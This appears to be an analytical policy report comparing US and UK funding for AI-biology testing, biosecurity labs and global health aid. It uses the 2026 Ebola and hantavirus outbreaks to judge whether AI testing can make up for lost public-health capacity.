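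UNAIDS estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, the lowest number in more than 30 years. This is hard to reconcile with the most severe projections for that year, but deaths might have fallen further without the cuts. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites a model that attributes more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025 to disruptions at PEPFAR. The UNAIDS figure is also partly modeled, and Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions as global HIV response is hit* warns that less testing leaves more infections and deaths unrecorded. People who catch HIV because they lost preventive medicine usually take years to become ill.

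The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* reports that about 200,000 more children are believed to have died in 2025 than in 2024. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected 690,000 extra deaths among children under five in 2025 from the loss of USAID funding alone. The two numbers measure slightly different things, because child deaths had been falling and the proper comparison would have been a continued fall, not the 2024 total. Even so, the reported increase is well below the projection.

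Conditions are probably worst where people depended on emergency aid. USAID's humanitarian spending fell by 27% in fiscal year 2025, and its new commitments fell by 62%. In Yemen, American cuts to the World Food Programme ended food assistance for 2.4 million people. The Center for Global Development also cites rising deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps near Myanmar, and a spike in malaria deaths in northern Cameroon. War, drought and cuts by other donors contributed to some of these crises, so not every death is due to American policy.

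Nobody has a reliable total of the deaths caused by the loss of global health aid. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from the affected places, but no such data exist yet. Jeremy Konyndyk of Refugees International told CNN that some of the clinics that used to record deaths have closed. A report by House Oversight Democrats cites an expert estimate of more than 600,000 preventable deaths in just over a year, but such totals come from models rather than death records.

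In April 2026 the Center for Global Development concluded that deaths from the aid cuts in fiscal year 2025 were probably much lower than it had forecast, except possibly in humanitarian emergencies. Because the center was revising its own forecast, its conclusion is a strong reason to distrust the higher estimates for that year. The center still worried about later years, because HIV programs had kept patients on drugs partly by cutting tests and staff, and some programs may have been using up money they had received before the cuts.

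### Outbreak detection abroad

Some of the canceled programs looked for outbreaks directly. STOP Spillover, a USAID project led by Tufts University, searched for places in Africa and Asia where animal viruses were likely to infect people. Other projects trained laboratory staff, moved samples to laboratories and helped health ministries collect reports of unusual illness. CDC's global health staff did similar work, and many of them lost their jobs in 2025.

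Programs for a single disease also help find others. The global polio program pays for field workers and laboratories that look for paralysis in children and poliovirus in sewage. In 2014 Nigeria used its polio staff and emergency center to stop an Ebola outbreak. According to the Pandora Report, the global polio program's budget was due to fall by 30% in 2026, largely because the United States left the WHO. The program's managers planned to give surveillance priority. The health workers whom PEPFAR no longer pays might also have been the first to notice a patient with an unfamiliar disease.

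Early reports overstated the immediate loss of money for this work. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite a March 2025 estimate that the cancellations could cut aid for surveillance of epidemics and emerging diseases by 87%. According to later figures from the Center for Global Development, USAID's spending on pandemics and emerging threats rose from $491 million in fiscal year 2024 to $606 million in 2025, while its new commitments fell by 21%, to $590 million. The increase may partly reflect bills for earlier work and the cost of closing contracts, so it does not show that surveillance improved. A project can lose trained people and the trust of local clinics within weeks, and later funding may not bring them back.

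Poor countries have little money of their own to replace these programs. According to the OECD, almost 80% of what low-income countries spend on preventing and responding to pandemics comes from foreign sources. The OECD projects that health aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo will fall by 46.6% and aid to Uganda by 53.5%. Both countries faced Ebola in 2026.

Early detection limits the damage from both natural and deliberate outbreaks. If cases double every week, a three-week delay leaves eight times as many people to treat and trace. An attacker could release a pathogen in a country with few laboratories, where it might spread for longer before anyone identified it. Samples from the earliest patients are especially useful for working out whether a pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or an attack.

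### Present deaths and possible attacks

One could try to compare health aid with AI-biology testing by lives saved per dollar. The most CAISI could spend in 2026 is $10 million, which would save about 2,900 lives if spent on health aid at the Center for Global Development's average cost per life saved. To save as many lives on average, $10 million of testing would have to lower the chance that year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill one million people by about 0.3 percentage points. For an attack that would kill 10 million, the reduction would have to be about 0.03 points.

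Nobody knows the chance of such an attack well enough to detect a change that small. Estimates for aid are rough, but they draw on decades of data about real patients, while no AI-assisted biological attack has killed anyone on this scale. Whether testing seems worth the money depends on how likely someone thinks a pandemic caused by an attack is. Some aid could also help defend against an attack, since a laboratory that diagnoses measles this year could identify an engineered virus later.

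Even a precise answer would show only where the money would do more good, not that officials cut aid in order to test AI models. A government can neglect a cheap way to save lives without spending the money on anything better.

There is little evidence linking the aid cuts to the government's AI-biosecurity programs. None of the rescinded money went to CAISI, which is funded through a different bill. Officials justified the cuts by citing self-reliance, vaccine safety and American interests, not AI.

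Other donors also combined the two policies differently. Cavalcanti and colleagues list announced aid cuts of 30% by the Netherlands and 25% by Belgium, neither of which joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a national member. Japan has had such an institute since 2024 and, according to Think Global Health, increased its health aid in 2026. These examples show that governments can cut aid without building an AI testing program and can fund both at once, though they don't show what American officials were thinking.

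## Britain's spending on AI testing, biosecurity and aid

Britain also expanded AI testing while cutting foreign aid, under governments with different politics from Trump's. A Conservative government founded AISI in 2023, and Labour governments under Keir Starmer and, since July 2026, Andy Burnham have increased its funding. Starmer's government said it was cutting aid to pay for defense. It also invested heavily in protecting Britain itself from disease, so its choices help test explanations of the American ones.

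### How AISI's budget grew

AISI began in the spring of 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a handful of AI researchers. By May 2026 it had £360 million in government funding, according to The Star. It now reports more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

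These sums probably cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with CAISI's annual appropriation. But even spread over six years, £360 million would be £60 million (about $80 million) a year. That is eight times the most CAISI could spend from its 2026 appropriation, and close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need.

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI testing to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This looks too high. Federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so AISI would have to cost more than $200 million a year for the estimate to be right. CAISI's funding would still fall far short of a lower estimate.

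AISI's size and expertise probably help it get access to new models. In the spring of 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The budget figures don't separate biology from AISI's other subjects, so Britain's spending on AI-biology testing is as hard to isolate as America's.

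### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The extra money for AISI was part of a package that Chancellor John Healey, the finance minister, announced on October 24, 2026, four days before his budget. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the total at £600 million. The largest item was £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

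AISI measures how AI models could help an attacker, while the lab will use AI for defense. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. Ministers hope this structure will let it hire from industry and move as fast as a company.

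One of its main partners will be the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which monitors infectious diseases and leads the response to outbreaks. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies and on how to regulate AI-designed medicines. The initiative also includes the animal health agency and the defense ministry's science laboratory.

UKHSA already collects data that such a lab could use. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report, describes a network of 18 hospital sites setting up a service to read all the genetic material in samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. Standard tests look for particular microbes, but this method can also find unexpected ones. It took seven hours on average to produce a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospital sites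 also send data to a UKHSA platform that looks for national trends.

An AI system might spot an unfamiliar virus in these data sooner than a person would. But at the launch, officials did not explain how the lab would access health data or who would decide how to respond when it raised an alarm. Ben Spencer, who speaks on AI for the opposition Conservatives, called the package a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy, according to The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026).

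### AI companies as funders of biosecurity

Ministers say the lab has up to £300 million in backing, but only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged the rest in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind biodefense program. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and tools, with no stated value.

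The £300 million total overstates what the lab can spend because it includes credits, which let the lab use a company's models without paying for them. The lab can't use credits to pay virologists or buy equipment, and any it doesn't need are worth nothing to it. Their stated value presumably reflects the prices customers pay, and they probably cost the company less.

Access may matter more than the credits. Companies block many biological requests in their public products, including some that scientists may need answered to work on a vaccine. A government could not easily buy this access elsewhere, since only a few companies have models this capable.

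The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a bad result could embarrass either company or delay a release. Ministers might be slower to act on such a result if their new biosecurity lab relied on the same companies. Keeping the lab separate from AISI reduces this problem, but AISI also has company backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended.

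Free credits could also make the lab dependent on its donors. If it builds its tools around their models, then when the credits run out it will have to pay for access or rebuild the tools. Having more than one supplier reduces this risk, and the government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

There is a good case for making AI companies pay toward biosecurity, because their products may add to the danger. A tax would take longer to set up than a voluntary pledge, but companies could not choose what to support or when to stop. Much depends on terms that ministers did not include in the launch announcement, such as how long the commitments last and whether a company can withdraw after a dispute.

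### Aid cuts to pay for defense

Starmer announced on February 25, 2025 that Britain would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The campaign group Results UK (2026) notes that this broke a promise in Labour's election manifesto. ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029*, from the official watchdog for British aid, records that the government made the cut to fund an increase in defense spending. The money was not for AISI, which ministers had renamed the same month.

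Conservative governments had already cut aid from the legal target of 0.7%. Hill (2026), in *Little Britain or Great Britain?*, calls the decline a "bipartisan project". ICAI expects aid to fall 42%, from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027–28, with nearly half of the drop in 2026–27.

Some of the remaining aid is spent in Britain, because international rules let donors count the cost of supporting refugees during their first year in the country. ICAI calculates that without those costs, aid would be about 0.24% of national income in 2027–28. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* projects that total aid will also fall £412 million short of the new 0.3% target in 2027. When asked in November 2026 whether the government would reach 0.3%, the minister Kirsty McNeill replied that it had set aid budgets as fixed cash amounts, so the share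 could be higher or lower in any year (UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026)).

Britain's spending on AI testing is far too small to explain its cut in aid. The £120 million that AISI gained in October 2026 is less than 2% of the £6.5 billion fall in yearly aid, and AISI will probably spend it over several years. Ministers also announced this funding 20 months after they decided to cut aid.

### What happened to global health programs

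The Foreign Office, which manages most British aid, initially planned to cut its health spending from £974.8 million in 2024–25 to £527 million in 2025–26, according to Devex's *How UK aid cuts will impact women’s health*. The government warned in its own assessment that reductions in health spending "risk an increase in disease burden and ultimately in deaths", as The Independent's *UK admits foreign aid cuts could see deaths rise* reports.

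Planned health spending in later years is harder to work out because the Foreign Office has merged its health budget with those for education, gender equality, governance and other work. *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality of aid cuts* (2026), by Bond, the British network of aid organizations, compares the merged budget with the old ones combined. The merged budget falls by 52% in 2026–27 and then recovers, but in 2028–29 it would still be 19% lower than the combined total in 2024–25. These figures don't show how much of the recovery will go to health.

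Ministers favored large international funds. They pledged £1.25 billion to Gavi for 2026 to 2030 and £850 million to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, for 2026 to 2028. Britain had promised £1.65 billion to Gavi for the previous five years and £1 billion to the Global Fund for the previous three, so the new pledges are about 24% and 15% smaller, before inflation, though the UK government's *Foreign Secretary sets out new innovative development reforms* describes this support as safeguarded. Kennedy announced a much larger cut, saying the United States would give Gavi nothing.

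Several programs that look for outbreaks fared worse. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they planned to end funding for the global polio program and for the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for and detect outbreaks. The chair of Parliament's International Development Committee warned that the changes "make the whole world more vulnerable", according to Dunton (2026), in *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts*.

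In 2025 the government also decided to close the Fleming Fund, which helped laboratories in Africa and Asia track drug-resistant infections. A newer project, BRIDGe, will work with partner countries to build surveillance of drug resistance. It is probably much smaller, because the security fund that pays for it has allocated only £15 million to filling gaps in biological security.

Aid to individual countries is moving from long-term development to emergencies. ICAI lists 11 longstanding partners, including Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi, whose yearly allocations will fall to £5 million each by 2028–29. In Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, British programs had supported health, nutrition and clean water. The Center for Global Development's *Will Burnham's Reform Agenda Come to International Development?* puts the cuts for Malawi and several others at about 90%, while Ukraine,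 Sudan, Palestine and Lebanon keep their full allocations. Starmer's government published these plans days before Burnham took over, so he could still change them.

### Laboratories and preparedness at home

Within Britain, investment in biosecurity grew. The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which will deal with deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks alike:

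- £1 billion for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge.
- £580 million for a new defense laboratory at Porton Down.
- £250 million during this Parliament, apparently for UKHSA's planned campus at Harlow. (The progress report lists this sum under Harwell, where Moderna has its vaccine center, but elsewhere gives Harlow as UKHSA's site.)

Most of this is promised capacity that does not yet exist. In July 2026 Weybridge was building temporary facilities and finishing the design of its main ones, and UKHSA was awaiting final approval for its Harlow plans.

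On March 25, 2026, the British government published a pandemic preparedness strategy with about £1 billion for vaccines, treatments, surveillance and mass testing. Six days earlier, it had confirmed it would stop supporting the international Pandemic Fund. It also ran Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic drill with thousands of participants, and began testing wastewater at 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens.

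These projects don't show whether UKHSA's everyday capacity grew. The progress report gives no yearly budget or staff total for the agency, which shrank sharply after mass COVID-19 testing ended in 2022. A new laboratory doesn't guarantee enough people to staff it or to trace contacts during an outbreak. The report is also the government's account of its own work, so it is good evidence of what ministers chose to fund but weaker evidence of how well the country would cope with an outbreak.

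The difference from the United States is especially clear for mRNA vaccines. Moderna opened a research and manufacturing center at Harwell in September 2025, a month after BARDA began winding down its mRNA projects. The company's bird flu vaccine, which lost its American funding in May 2025, entered a trial in April 2026 that is due to enroll about 4,000 adults, three-quarters of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

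Britain is behind the United States on synthesis screening. Its rules for DNA suppliers and their customers are still voluntary, and the government plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to make them law.

### How the two countries' choices compare

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing | £360 million for AISI by May 2026, then £120 million more | Up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026 |
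| Preparedness at home | £1.83 billion for laboratories and about £1 billion for pandemics | CDC budget almost level, but staff lost and vaccine projects ended |
| Foreign aid | Planned fall of 42% between 2023 and 2027–28 | USAID closed, and 16% less in the 2026 foreign aid bill |
| Gavi | £1.25 billion for 2026 to 2030 | Administration announced an end to funding, but Congress approved $300 million for 2026 |
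| Main reason for cutting aid | Defense spending | Self-reliance and American interests |

Britain spent more on AI testing than the United States and also did more to protect public health at home. This suggests that AI testing does not tend to displace domestic disease control, because if it did, the country with the bigger testing program would probably have cut disease control more. However, two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

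Britain announced its aid cut in advance and published three years of plans, which gave recipients some warning, whereas the American freeze stopped programs within days. British ministers did not attack vaccines or pandemic research when they explained the cut, so health aid can fall without hostility to public health.

A single rationale fits Britain's choices better than the American ones. In the foreword to the July 2026 progress report, the minister Darren Jones called national security "the first duty of government". That priority would explain spending more on defense, AI testing and domestic laboratories while spending less abroad. A large cut to disease control in Britain would have been hard to reconcile with it. But the priority distinguishes domestic from foreign spending rather than AI from public health, and within Britain spending on both AI and public health grew. Ending support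 for outbreak detection in other countries is also hard to square with national security, because infections cross borders.

According to ICAI, the five largest aid donors (Germany, the United States, Britain, Japan and France) all announced aid cuts in 2025. The Star lists Japan and France, but not Germany, among the countries with institutes similar to AISI, so having such an institute is a poor guide to whether a country cuts aid.

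### What one comparison can establish

A government can expand AI testing and cut health aid without sharing the Trump administration's views on vaccines, as Britain did. But the British and American cases are not fully independent. Trump had pressed European allies to spend more on defense, which probably influenced Starmer's decision to cut aid, and the two countries' AI testing bodies work closely together.

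British departments compete for shares of a total set by the Treasury, so in principle any pound spent on AISI could have gone to aid. But ministers openly said that the money cut from aid would go to defense. This counts against the idea that AI-biosecurity programs grow at the expense of public health, though it is only modest evidence about the American decisions.

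## Outbreaks in 2026 and what AI biodefense needs from public health

The health system would respond to an AI-assisted attack much as it does to a natural outbreak. In 2026, after the cuts, natural outbreaks of Ebola in central Africa and hantavirus on a cruise ship tested that response. They show which parts of it worked and which were slow, although neither virus spreads as easily as flu.

### An attack step by step

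Suppose someone with a little laboratory training uses an AI model to solve problems they could not solve alone, makes a contagious virus and releases it in an American city. AI testing is useful mainly before the release. Tests might have led the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, or a DNA supplier might have rejected the person's order.

Some days later, a doctor sees several patients with severe pneumonia who test negative for the usual infections, and calls the local health department. A state laboratory checks their samples for known threats and sends CDC anything it cannot identify. Investigators ask the patients where they have been, and if the virus looks engineered, the FBI joins the investigation. Health departments isolate the sick and monitor their contacts, while NIH and BARDA look for a vaccine or drug that the stockpile and the states can deliver.

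| Step | Who does it | What AI testing adds | What has changed since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the attack | AI developers, CAISI, DNA suppliers | Finds dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Testing expanded, and stricter screening applies in full from October 2027 |
| Noticing unusual illness | Doctors, local and state health departments | Almost nothing | HHS tried to take back $11.4 billion in grants, and a court protected the states that sued |
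| Confirming the pathogen | State laboratories, CDC | May suggest which pathogens to prepare tests for | CDC lost staff, with an unclear effect on its laboratories |
| Tracing the source | Disease investigators, FBI | May produce leads if companies report misuse | CDC lost at least 430 posts in global epidemiology and surveillance, though some may have returned |
| Isolating cases | Health departments, hospitals | Nothing | The president wants to end hospital preparedness grants, which Congress still funds |
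| Making and delivering countermeasures | NIH, BARDA, the stockpile, states | May suggest which threats to prepare for | BARDA wound down its mRNA projects |

Healthcare Ready's *As Federal Public Health Disaster Capacity Shrinks, NGOs and Industry Must Prepare* adds clear communication, spare hospital capacity and supply chains to the list of response needs, and none of these depends on AI testing either.

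Prevention lowers the chance of an attack, and the later steps lower the number of deaths if one happens, so losses in one can cancel gains in the other. Nobody knows the real percentages, but if testing made an attack 10% less likely and a weaker response made it 20% deadlier, expected deaths would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

### Ebola in Congo and Uganda

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its northeastern Ituri province on May 15, 2026. By December 2, the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 was larger. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola that had no approved vaccine or treatment.

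The virus had spread for weeks before anyone identified it. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that CDC estimated the first person caught it around April 1, and that the Red Cross thinks three of its workers had contact with it in late March. BBC News' *We are chasing Ebola virus* (2026) puts the start earlier, at least three months before the declaration.

On April 30 a laboratory in Bunia, the largest city in Ituri, tested the first samples on GeneXpert, the machine that Congo mainly relies on to find Ebola. The results were negative because the machine could not detect this species, the head of Congo's national laboratory said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Officials sent samples to his laboratory in Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away. It found the virus in 8 of 13, according to WHO's *Democratic Republic of the Congo confirms new Ebola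 outbreak*. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, so the outbreak was about five times as large as the West African outbreak was when it was announced.

Using the wrong test caused a delay of about two weeks. But if the Red Cross workers caught the virus in late March, a month had already passed before anyone tested a sample, so the longer delay was in noticing the disease. WHO blamed medical staff in Ituri for failing to recognize it, according to The Washington Post's *Ebola responders say aid cuts by Western nations left them ill* (2026).

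The same virus reached Uganda, where it infected 20 people and killed two. Uganda declared its outbreak over on July 28, according to *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026). Ugandan officials had the advantages of knowing what to look for and not working in a war zone. Still, their success shows that health workers could stop this virus without a vaccine.

In Congo, health workers have recently checked on 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, below their 95% target. WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, a lack of money and transport, poor phone coverage and people's fear. A missed contact may fall ill at home and infect relatives.

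### Whether the cuts delayed detection

Several losses of capacity in Congo are well documented. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that funding for humanitarian workers, apparently across the country, fell from more than $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the Trump administration's first year. The International Rescue Committee, an aid group, reduced its coverage in Ituri from five health zones to two. USAID had trained people to ship samples and once helped pay for a plane to carry samples out of remote areas. In 2026, badly packed samples and canceled flights slowed the diagnosis.

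The administration also made Ebola a lower priority. Nicholas Enrich, a former USAID health official, testified that the agency's staff were told in 2025 to "deprioritize" work on Ebola and disease surveillance. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* adds that aid groups then laid off community health workers and others.

Showing that these losses delayed detection in 2026 is harder, because it requires knowing where the earliest patients lived, whether a canceled program had covered the area, and whether its workers would have recognized a rare disease. Former USAID employees think the cuts made a difference. An American official, quoted by KRDO, said that "no specific person or program" at USAID in the region would have detected the outbreak. Neither side is neutral, since the former employees want to defend their work and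 the official wants to defend the decision to end it.

Some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. GeneXpert could not detect the virus before the cuts either, and fighting in Ituri made travel dangerous. Two Congolese officials told Reuters that funerals had spread the virus before anyone raised the alarm, according to MyJoyOnline. American health funding for Congo was $165.8 million in fiscal year 2025, up from $146.4 million before the 2018 outbreak. That figure excludes most humanitarian aid, which fell much further.

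Atul Gawande, who led global health work at USAID under Biden, told the *Washington Post* that an outbreak in 2022 took less than 48 hours to detect and killed one person. He was probably referring to a case in eastern Congo caused by the more common Zaire species. The standard test does detect that species, so the case is not a fair comparison for the laboratory delay.

The 99% figure in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026) could also mislead. Spending on an emergency normally falls when the emergency ends, and most of those five years came before Trump returned to office.

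The cuts probably contributed to the delay, because they removed people whose job was to notice unusual deaths. But nobody has measured how many days they added, and the rare species and the war might have hidden the outbreak for weeks even with full funding.

### How quickly the United States responded

After Congo confirmed the outbreak, the American response was at least as fast as in earlier ones. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), from a health policy research group, compares it with the two largest previous outbreaks:

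| | West Africa, from 2014 | Congo, 2018–20 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from confirmation until CDC activated its emergency center | 110 days | 10 months | 2 days |
| Early American money | $21 million in six months | $98 million in the first year | $375 million pledged in two months |
| First vaccine trials | February and March 2015 | Vaccine already available | July 2026 |
| Formal coordination with WHO | Yes | Yes | No |

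The funding row compares money provided with money pledged, although the State Department had already committed $270 million by June 12. Vaccine researchers also knew more at the start than researchers did in 2014. Even so, the figures are evidence against the claim that the United States could no longer respond. CDC had 23 field staff in Congo by July, compared with 17 at a similar or later stage of the 2018–20 outbreak.

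The government had more trouble learning about the outbreak. Congo notified WHO of a suspected outbreak on May 5, but CDC's incident manager said the United States heard about it on May 14, a day before the declaration. The administration's global health strategy relies on agreements with individual countries and would require partners to report an outbreak to Washington within a day of detecting it, according to News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026). The United States had signed a health agreement with Congo in February. Learning of the outbreak nine days after WHO is a poor early result for this approach, unless the outbreak counts as detected only once a laboratory confirmed it.

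Some problems came from policy rather than a lack of capacity. The U.S. government barred travelers who had recently been in Congo, including American citizens on commercial flights, and sent two infected American health workers to Germany. *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026) reports that at least three of the 13 specialized U.S. treatment centers had agreed to treat two American doctors, which suggests that the centers had room. It also reports that one of the doctors had come home for treatment after an exposure in 2018.

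The outbreak continued despite early funding, and confirmed cases more than tripled between July 30 and December 2. The White House asked Congress for $1.4 billion in emergency funding in June, but Congress had not approved it by late July. The White House did not name a director for biological emergencies until July.

### Hantavirus on a cruise ship

The Dutch ship *MV Hondius* left Ushuaia, Argentina, on April 1, 2026 with 121 passengers and 61 crew, according to AJMC (2026). A passenger died on April 11. On May 2 Britain reported a cluster of severe respiratory illnesses to WHO, and a laboratory identified hantavirus the same day. Rodents carry hantaviruses. The virus on the ship was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass between people.

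WHO (2026) counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had traveled on the ship. Health authorities followed contacts in 33 countries and territories, and none of those who had not been on board fell ill. Spain coordinated the evacuation in Tenerife with help from WHO and European agencies, according to UN Geneva's *Hantavirus-hit ship evacuation completed, quarantines begin* (2026).

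The American part of the response also worked. The State Department, ASPR and CDC brought 18 people to a quarantine unit in Nebraska, while state and local health departments monitored passengers who had returned earlier. CDC assigned more than 100 employees at the peak. Monitoring ended on June 21 without a case in the United States, according to CDC (2026).

Officials were slower to warn doctors. Some passengers came home on April 24, but CDC did not alert clinicians until May 8, a former health official told Axios (*Hantavirus response raises readiness concerns*, 2026). Nobody knew that the illness was hantavirus until May 2, so CDC was responsible for at most six of those 14 days. The head of the association of local health officials said that New York learned about its passengers from a press release. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that HHS and CDC had immediately brought in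 experts and that WHO officials had praised the American role.

The cause of the slow communication is uncertain. In Stobbe's *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (2026), Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University said the CDC was "not even a player". Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Hondius Outbreak Shows What Happens When the CDC Retreats* (2026) calls the failures a predictable result of the administration's funding and policy decisions. But an alert takes only a few people to write, and weak leadership or political caution could explain the delay equally well as layoffs. The agency had gone more than nine months without a confirmed director, as KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* points out, and federal health officials were declining interviews.

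Two other cuts attracted attention but probably made little difference:

- CDC's ship sanitation program lost all its full-time civilian employees in 2025, according to Gounder. But the program inspects ships that visit American ports, and WHO thinks the first patients caught the virus on land before boarding.
- NIH ended a research network that was supporting a study of hantavirus in Argentina, at a cost of about $100,000. The study "almost certainly would not have prevented the outbreak", according to Scientific American's *Trump administration cut funding to study hantavirus* (2026). Losing it may make a future outbreak harder to understand.

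The success is weak evidence of how the country would cope with a more contagious virus. Andes virus usually needs close contact to spread, so a late alert did no visible harm. A six-day delay could let a flu-like virus pass through two generations of patients. The response also used programs that the administration wants to end or shrink. *The Public Health Response to Hantavirus* (McGowan, Christian and Nilz, 2026), written for the association of state health officials, credits hospital preparedness grants as well as CDC's grants to health departments.

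### What HHS says countermeasures would cost

HHS's own specialists think the country spends far too little on vaccines and drugs for emergencies. ASPR's legally required five-year plan, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which HHS published in July 2026, estimates that BARDA needs $33.2 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. At current funding levels, BARDA would get $5.3 billion over those years, or about $1.8 billion a year, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026).

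The president proposed the $1.8 billion for 2026, and it seems to include Project BioShield and pandemic flu as well as BARDA's main budget. Congress instead approved $1.9 billion for BARDA and BioShield, not counting flu.

The $33.2 billion is an estimate of need, not a budget request. The agencies calculated it without considering what else the government has to pay for, and ASPR states that it does not replace the president's budget. The 2027 request for BARDA and BioShield is about $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the $13.7 billion in the plan for BARDA that year.

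Most of this gap did not come from the 2025 cuts. ASPR writes that Congress has never provided enough to meet all the requirements, and the previous plan had a higher five-year total. Agencies also have a reason to give high estimates of their own needs. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a cohesive strategy for choosing priorities if Congress provides less.

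The plan still shows that HHS's specialists favor technologies that work against many threats, which fits poorly with BARDA's decision to give up mRNA projects. They also warn that some finished products could disappear if there isn't enough money to buy them for the stockpile, because these products have few other buyers.

### Whether AI tools can replace lost capacity

Nextgov reported in August 2025 that the federal chief information officer hoped AI could do the work of people who had left jobs across the government. Homeland Security officials say new technologies are forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has similar aims, but it will work alongside public laboratories.

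The Ebola outbreak shows where such tools might help. Software that searches clinic records for unusual groups of deaths might have raised an alarm in Ituri in April, but only if there were records to search, and people who die at home may never appear in them. AI could also help design a test that recognizes several species of Ebola. Such a test would have fixed a problem in this outbreak if someone had designed it in advance and paid to distribute it.

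After the declaration, Congo moved testing machines to a hospital near the center of the outbreak, which greatly reduced waiting times, according to WHO's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response* (2026). This depended more on equipment and trained staff than on better analysis. Contact tracing also requires people whom frightened families will talk to, and transport to reach those families.

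Vaccine design was not the main obstacle either. Trials of existing candidates began about two months after Congo confirmed the outbreak, and WHO's advisers were still meeting to prioritize the candidates on November 2 (WHO, 2026). AI might save more time with a virus nobody has studied, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

AI tools could therefore replace some analysts, and might do the job better, but they can't replace the health workers and laboratories that supply the data and act on the results. A government that buys the tools but cuts those workers may get earlier warning of some outbreaks but detect fewer overall.

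### Arguments about priorities

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center argue for "deterrence by resilience". They write that AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving more people abilities that once belonged to states, which strains deterrence that relies on blocking or punishing an attack. On this view, public health is part of AI biodefense, because an attack is less likely to achieve its purpose, and so less attractive, if a country can detect an outbreak early, identify the attacker and treat the sick. These capabilities may not deter someone who wants to kill regardless of the consequences, but they would still reduce deaths.

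Friedrichs, the former head of the pandemic office, reaches a similar conclusion by treating natural and deliberate threats as one task. Panjabi puts more emphasis on prevention, arguing that an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that governments should strengthen these barriers while they last. But his 2023 decision about bird flu relied on emergency-room data, so officials would also need working disease surveillance to detect the warning signs he wants them to agree on.

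Defenders of the cuts argue that reorganization improved the work. The State Department said that moving USAID's health work into one of its own bureaus had made American efforts "more aligned and effective". Kennedy has said he wants to restore CDC's focus on infectious disease. The quick release of money for Ebola partly supports the State Department's claim, but the late news of the outbreak and the lack of a White House coordinator in the first weeks weaken it. CDC's slow hantavirus alert is hard to reconcile with a sharper focus on infectious disease.

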